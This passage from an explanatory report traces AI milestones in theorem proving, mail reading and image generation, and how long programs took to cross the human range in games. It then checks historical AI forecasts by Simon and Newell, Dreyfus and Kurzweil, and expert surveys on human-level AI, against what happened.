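About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's description, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement matches the manuscript's claim. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript whose theorem is about two-dimensional objects, a condition the Lean version leaves out. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a similar mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach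 to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

McCune faced less of this difficulty, because the Robbins conjecture is three short equations and anyone can check whether he gave the program the right ones.

Mathematicians also publish errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers fifty theorems from one of the field's most respected journals. An AI audit found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false as stated. It also found mistakes in eleven of the Lean statements that people had written and reviewed for the dataset.

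So mistakes alone don't put the manuscripts below the human standard. Even if only the results with Lean proofs hold up, they cover about 150 families, which is more open questions than almost any mathematician settles in a career. By that count, the model is already beyond any single specialist. By the end of November 2026, specialists had read too few of its claims to fairly compare the share that are right with that of human mathematicians.

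Mathematicians had meanwhile begun to use such tools. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

| Result | Kind of program | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Implications between 4,694 laws, 2024–25 | Mostly search-based provers | Lean |
| Olympiad, 28 points, 2024 | Language model and search | Formal proofs and human markers |
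| Olympiad, 35 points, 2025 | Language models | Human markers |
| Improvements on 23 of 67 problems, 2025 | Language model and search | Scoring software |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, 2026 | Language model | Lean for about 42% of main results |

### The last encoding centre

Mail reading improved more gradually. The Postal Service closed its remote encoding centres one by one until only the first, in Salt Lake City, remained. The Salt Lake Tribune (2016) reports that when this centre opened in 1994, the Postal Service expected it to run for ten years. USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that the centre still had more than 730 employees at its thirtieth anniversary.

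| Year | Centres | Images keyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion a year |
| 2021 | 1 | 4.7 million a day |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million a day |

The 1997 figure comes from the Tribune and is further evidence that Srihari and Setlur's figure of 24 billion for 1996 is misdated. The 2021 figure comes from NALC, the letter carriers' union, and the 2024 figure from Postal Times' *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*. At 2.3 million images a day, people key about 840 million a year, 96% fewer than in 1997. Americans now send less than half as much first-class mail as in 2001, so part of the fall comes from lower mail volume rather than better machines.

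The best public clue to the current encode rate comes from one plant. According to Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*, Steve Hilton, a manager at the Salt Lake City distribution centre, told CBS News that about 75,000 of the three million letters there each day go to the encoding centre. The machines therefore handle 97.5% without help, but most of those letters have printed addresses or barcodes. If one letter in four were handwritten and all the failures were handwritten letters, the rate for handwriting would be 90%, about what it was in the mid-2000s. If only one in ten were handwritten, it would be 75%.

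Hilton's plant may also be unusual. If 2.5% of all mail needed a person, 2.3 million images a day would come from only 92 million pieces of mail, but the Postal Service handles around 300 million.

The people who remain key about 900 images an hour, according to an undated USPS profile, compared with 650 to 750 in the early 1990s. They average eight keystrokes an image, so they can't be typing many addresses in full. Some images are still difficult because of handwriting in which an N could be an R. Others have the address lines in the wrong order, often because the sender is abroad and doesn't know the American format. Cheryl Robertson, who has worked at the centre since 2001 and whose job includes training new keyers, says the staff also enter change-of-address and customs forms. According to NALC, they have also labelled images for training AI.

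Most of the typing disappeared, but this evidence does not give a date for human-level reading because there is still no published machine error rate to compare with the typists' 2%.

### Blind tests of machine pictures

In 1995 painting had no human score to compare machines against, but it now has something close to one. Image generators, which became widely available in 2022, learn from a vast number of captioned images and produce pictures from written descriptions. In the autumn of 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 26 pictures from image generators and 24 well-regarded human works, ranging from fifteenth-century panels to digital illustrations. It asked them to say which were which and to name a favourite.

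In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants, who on average judged 60.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The results differ for Boden's two versions of the artistic Turing test, in which a work must either pass for human work or be valued as highly as human work.

| | Machine pictures | Human pictures |
|---|---|---|
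| Share that viewers judged human-made | 42% | 63% |
| Share of viewers' favourites | 55.6% | 44.4% |

The machine pictures narrowly failed to pass as human work, since viewers judged the human pictures to be human 1.5 times as often. But machine pictures made up 52% of the total and won slightly more than that share of favourites. Six of the ten most popular favourites were made by machines.

Smaller studies give similar recognition rates. In Gajewska's experiment, viewers correctly identified 66% of human paintings and 56% of machine ones. The blog's readers identified 63% and 58%. In *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), people did better, picking out images by the generator DALL-E 3 with 72% accuracy on average. Individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 89%, and paintings and cartoons were generally harder to judge than realistic photographs. One explanation is that people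 know what a real landscape or face looks like, but a painter can put anything on a canvas.

Knowing or suspecting who made a picture also changes what people say about it. Chen and colleagues found that viewers called their own favourite human-made 77% of the time, while other people judging the same pictures called them human-made 55% of the time. Among viewers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% still chose a machine-made picture as their favourite, and four fifths of those viewers believed a person had made it. Earlier experiments found that viewers like a painting less when told a machine made it.

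The test, like Cohen's exhibition, showed only selected machine pictures, which weakens it. People who make AI art supplied the pictures, and the organiser rejected any with obvious faults such as garbled text, so the test compared good human work with the best that skilled users could get from a generator. The readers of one blog are also not a random sample, and some make AI art themselves. The result is still far stronger evidence than anything available for AARON.

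### The gaps in years

| Field | First success | Level reached then | Measure of human level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving what follows from short equations | 1996 | One open problem, after much human preparation | Nobody has scored people on the same questions | No fair measure |
| Contest mathematics | 1996 | None: EQP could not have read the problems | Olympiad gold medal, 2025 | 29 years |
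| Research mathematics | 1996 | One open problem | Results that specialists accept, 2026 | 30 years, if enough of the manuscripts hold up |
| Reading handwritten addresses | 1996 | At most 14% of handwritten letters by early 1997 | Accuracy of trained typists, but no published machine error rate | No fair measure |
| Painting | 1995 | One exhibited picture a day | Viewers' favourites in a blind test, 2024 | 29 years, for a different kind of program |

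The three gaps of about thirty years are not independent, so their similarity does not establish a pattern. All three start in the mid-1990s because this history starts there, and all three end in the mid-2020s because large neural networks became good at mathematics and pictures at about the same time. Any other skill that had its first success in 1996 and was mastered by the same networks would also have a gap of about thirty years.

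The time each field took depends heavily on which success is counted as the first. Research mathematics took about 45 years if the count starts with the open questions that Argonne's provers answered in the early 1980s, and art took about 50 if it starts with AARON's first drawings in the early 1970s. EQP solved a problem that had defeated the specialists, so one could also argue that theorem proving took no time at all. But EQP did this only once, which is why the later evidence on breadth matters.

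### From beginner to champion

Games allow a more consistent count, because programs and people can be measured on the same scale. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a weak human player to that of the best. Its website summarizes the results for chess, Go, StarCraft (a computer strategy game) and image recognition (AI Impacts, 2020). The checkers figure below comes from the dates of two programs, Samuel's of 1956 and Chinook.

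| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Beating novices, 1956 | Overtaking the champion, 1994 | 38 years |
| Chess | Beginner, by 1957 | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

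For checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* quotes Schaeffer's account of how easily Samuel's program beat novices when it appeared on television. The chess figure is uncertain at both ends. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* takes its starting date from Moravec's chart, whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above beginner level around 1950. The end date depends on how human level is defined. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the starting date, but players of his strength could still draw matches with machines for several years afterwards.

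The photograph test took only three years partly because its human range is narrow. An untrained person can name most everyday objects, and training mainly helps with fine distinctions, such as telling apart over a hundred breeds of dog. Chess has a wider range, from someone who has just learned the rules to the best player alive. The time machines take to cross the human range therefore depends on how much people's abilities vary as well as how fast machines improve.

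The speed of progress can also change sharply within one game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to cross the whole range and spent most of that time below professional level. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. Someone who measured the pace of computer Go in 2010 would have expected these wins to come much later.

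### Tasks missing from the list

These crossing times come from tasks that machines eventually mastered or nearly mastered. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists three board games, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs. It doesn't list household chores, because no machine has finished crossing the range of human performance on them.

Leaving out unfinished tasks makes the typical gap look too short. Suppose programmers started on ten tasks in 1960, and the tasks took 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years. A list of completed tasks made in 2020 would leave out the four slowest. The six on the list took an average of 35 years, while the average for all ten is 55.

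A smaller bias runs the other way, because a list of tasks with interesting histories also leaves out skills at which machines overtook people too quickly for anyone to record the transition. The first electronic computers, for example, were better at long multiplication from the start than everyone from schoolchildren to prodigies.

First successes also have a selection problem, because people remember EQP's proof but not the provers' failures. Measuring from a famous success means starting at an unusually good moment for the program. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempted problems is valuable, whatever its other faults, because it includes failures. Sutherland has asked the company to publish those failures as well.

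### Whether the old methods survived

People still use programs from McCune's line of work. Vampire's main rule, superposition, was developed from paramodulation, and Prover9's users still discard long equations as McCune did. Equations of size 55 or less are enough to prove every true implication in Tao's project. McCune's limit for the Robbins problem was 70.

Ju and Dong (2026) say early symbolic programs could not cope with the rapid growth of possibilities in larger problems, and they credit learning from data with reviving the field. This is right for research mathematics, where even stating a problem can take pages of definitions, but symbolic search is still hard to beat on short equations. Language models replaced provers mainly on questions that provers could never have handled. McCune's separation of finding a proof from checking it is still in use, with a language model finding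 the proof and Lean checking it in place of his small program.

The method used to sort mail spread furthest. The network that LeCun and colleagues trained on ZIP code digits in 1989 was an early convolutional network. Bolan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict whether one algebraic law implies another from the text of the two laws alone. It was right 99.7% of the time, and 92% of the time when trained on only a thousandth of the pairs. Its predictions are not proofs, and even at 99.7% accuracy it was wrong about some 66,000 pairs, but the predictions could be used to choose which implications a prover tries first.

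Later image generators did not build on Cohen's approach. They contain nothing like his rules about wrists, shoulders and the brightness of neighbouring colours, and learned to draw bodies from pictures instead. AARON assembled each figure from a fixed set of joints, so it could not add a finger by accident. Image generators sometimes draw malformed hands, and the organiser of the 2024 test had to screen their pictures for them.

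## Forecasts and expert surveys checked against events

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted a date by which computers would do what EQP, Deep Blue and EMI did decades later. Simon presented their joint work in a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The speech was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

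### Simon and Newell's ten years

The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints four predictions from 1957 in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The first three were that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which is so broad that it could hardly be wrong.

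The ten years ran out in November 1967.

| Prediction | Milestone of the 1990s | Delay | On the most generous reading | On a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | 29½ years | The same | At least 36 years |
| Important new theorem | EQP, October 1996 | 29 years | 9 years | 59 years or more |
| Music of aesthetic value | EMI in Oregon, October 1997 | 30 years | No delay | No agreed test |

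Chess is the clearest case. Programs could not enter the world championship, so a match against the champion is the fairest substitute. But top players still drew matches with programs in 2003, so a judge who thinks a champion should be clearly better than everyone else would pick a later date than the first win against the champion.

The theorem forecast is harder to score because "discover" and "important" are open to interpretation. EQP discovered a proof, but Robbins had thought of the statement sixty years earlier. The problem was well known and Tarski had failed to solve it, yet McCune's group knew of only a few theoretical applications. The four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976, is much more famous, but they devised the argument themselves. A strict reading would require a program to find both an important statement and its proof.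 The best candidates are OpenAI's manuscripts of 2026, which count only if specialists accept them and the model chose its own questions. Accepting the Robbins proof seems a fair compromise, since experts had cared about the answer and failed to find it.

Simon told his audience that ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing music, and that a competent judge had found the result "aesthetically interesting". If one judge's approval is enough, his prediction about music had nearly come true before he made it. EMI met a higher standard when listeners in Oregon mistook its piece for one by Bach, though they were not critics.

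The three delays in the table are similar partly because the milestones were all chosen from the 1990s. Still, in each case, what was forecast to take ten years took about forty.

Simon was extrapolating from first successes, as people did again in the 1990s. He cited a program that found proofs in logic, another that played a "pretty fair game" of checkers, and several that played rudimentary chess. He warned that such examples were still very few. He also mentioned a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. He gave no date for reading handwriting, and a machine first sorted hand-addressed mail 39 years later.

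The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollections of a chess expert who had read about the chess program behind the forecast. He laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess" to believe it, and in this case knowing the task was more useful for judging the forecast than knowing the technology.

### Dreyfus's opposite forecast

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed such claims in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He described a recurring pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. He thought decent chess programs were still far off. He also argued that computers could not handle ambiguous language, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes quite unlike what programs did.

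Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged these points by Dreyfus remarkably accurate for their time. But Dreyfus went further, writing that "the boundary may be near" for computers, that nothing could yet be done directly towards intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata". Chess programs, address readers and language models all run on digital computers. In 1967, Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT.

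Dreyfus gave no dates, so nobody can measure his error in years. His list of obstacles was a good guide for about three decades, until learning programs began to overcome them. For someone planning in 1965, Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon to the next ten years but a worse one to the next sixty.

This was hard to know at the time, because Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing, while Simon and Newell had written some of the best programs in existence. Armstrong and colleagues find the same problem in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Its organisers were as expert as anyone alive, yet they thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts.

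### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's forecast about chess was much more accurate than Simon's. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the mid-1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998. Chess suited this kind of forecast because he could extrapolate from the steady rise in programs' ratings.

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains many predictions for 2009, several of them about art and music. He graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) and gave full marks to all four in this table.

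| Prediction for 2009 | Evidence Kurzweil gave |
|---|---|
| Most visual art is a collaboration between artists and intelligent software | Automatic red-eye removal, cameras that detect faces, editing tools in Photoshop |
| Wall displays with changing art, some of it made by software, are popular | Digital photo frames, video art at Los Angeles airport, AARON on a screen in his company's reception area |
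| Musicians routinely play with "cybernetic musicians" | Accompaniment software such as Apple's GarageBand |
| People who are not musicians can create music | Phone apps and the game *Guitar Hero* |

The evidence is too weak to justify the marks. Removing red eyes from a photograph is hardly an artistic collaboration. AARON did make original pictures, and tens of thousands of people downloaded it, but one screen in the reception area of Kurzweil's own company doesn't show that such displays were popular. *Guitar Hero* players press buttons in time with songs somebody else wrote. Each prediction describes something that existed in 2009, but the words "most", "popular" and "routinely" also specify how common it had to be.

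Kurzweil reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He claimed a success rate of 86%. For an independent score, Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" (27%) or "weakly true" (15%), and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the rest.

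Predictions that came true late can't explain much of the gap, because the volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Most of it must come from the volunteers and Kurzweil disagreeing about what the predictions meant. The data engineer Dan Luu gives an even lower figure of 7% in *futurist predictions*, but it isn't comparable because he graded a Wikipedia list that includes predictions from other years.

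Armstrong and colleagues thought a 42% success rate was impressive for such specific ten-year predictions. The twenty-year predictions, for 2019, did worse, with a success rate of 24%. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a later group of 34 volunteers marked 105 statements from the same book and judged 12% true, 12% weakly true and 52% plainly false. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality.

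### What surveys ask

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them, often to sell a book or promote a research programme. A survey can also reach researchers who would never volunteer a date.

Modern surveys ask about single tasks, such as writing a school essay, and about human-level AI as a whole. The usual term for the latter is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the surveys by AI Impacts, HLMI means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". These surveys ask some respondents how likely HLMI is by a given year, and others by what year it will reach a given probability, such as 50%.

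The researchers then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2045, although only one of the three thinks the chances are even.

| Survey | Responses | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Between 2040 and 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
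| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 on this question | 2047 |

The earliest survey in the table comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its forecast date looks optimistic beside the next two, but its standard was lower, since a machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the 2022 and 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

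Leaders of AI companies have made far bolder forecasts than the researchers in these surveys. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

### Task forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but some forecasts about individual tasks are old enough to check. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked experts about 32 tasks. None of them resembled reading addresses, which machines already did, but several involved writing or mathematics.

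| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Probably met on time for widely spoken languages |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 | Met about three years early, by chatbots |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | About 2050 | Probably met more than twenty years early |
| Routinely proving theorems fit for top journals, including choosing them | About 2060 | Possibly met in 2026 |
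| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 | Open |

The best comparison for the Putnam is the olympiad for school students, where language models reached gold-medal scores in 2025. A gold medal there does not amount to matching the best university students, but models have since done well on much harder problems, so the forecast of 2050 was almost certainly too late. The doubts about OpenAI's manuscripts that affect the strict reading of Simon and Newell's theorem also affect the journal forecast.

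In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a machine would prove a new theorem about three decades before one did. Researchers in 2016 may have made the opposite error, putting routine theorem proving by machines about three decades too late. Their forecasts for translation and essays were much closer, so accuracy on one kind of task does little to guarantee accuracy on another.

One-year forecasts are easier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. The same forecasters put HLMI at about 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that most of the forecasters with AI experience had five years or less. Predicting next year's benchmark scores correctly is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't test the assumption that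 high scores lead to a machine that can do every task.

### Wording and response rates

The most serious weakness of the HLMI dates is how much they depend on wording. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and others when machines could do every occupation. The first group's answer was 45 years, and the second's was about 120. In 2023, the answers to the same two questions were 2047 and 2116.

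These answers are inconsistent. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, 2116 rather than 2047. A newspaper could have reported either year as the experts' forecast for human-level AI. Perhaps people picture a particular surgeon or teacher when they read "occupation", but think of "every task" only in the abstract.

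Survey results also depend on who answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), a survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and presumably thought the goal was within reach. The AI Impacts surveys drew on a better sample by inviting authors from major conferences, but only about a fifth of them replied in 2016 and about 15% in 2023. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023, which suggests that traits such as seniority did not skew the sample much, but the opinions of those who never replied are unknown.

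### The spread of past predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, taking the middle of any range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and the dates showed no sign of converging over time. Their standard deviation was 26 years, excluding dates after 2100.

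Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. A date in that range is near enough to make the work sound important but too far off for anyone to check during the forecaster's current job. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, found little support. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

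Armstrong and Sotala's widely repeated finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. As a result, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

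Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although each contains few people. The correction doesn't show that any group's dates were accurate, and the wide spread remains. When two predictions are 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

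### Whether the milestones of the 1990s changed anyone's dates

Donald Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, and most expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That majority was right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022. The next comparable surveys came after 2000, so there are no answers from just before and just after Deep Blue's match or EQP's proof to show whether either event changed experts' forecasts.

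Individual forecasts don't show whether these milestones changed when people expected human-level AI. Moravec welcomed the milestones, but he had already predicted in 1988 that the necessary hardware would arrive around 2030. If people habitually predict human-level AI in about twenty years, their dates move later every year regardless of what machines achieve.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a survey of researchers from late 2019. Their forecasts for several individual tasks had moved earlier since 2016, but they gave human-level AI an even chance by 2060, almost the same date as before.

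The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had barely changed since 2016, then moved 13 years earlier between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, released between them, is a likely cause, but different people answered the two surveys, and other systems improved in the same year.

Walsh's survey came close to measuring opinion just after a milestone, because one of its groups consisted of readers of an online article about Libratus's win at poker. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2039, far earlier than the experts'. The poker result may have impressed them, but their lack of expertise could also explain the difference, and Walsh had no answers from them before the match.
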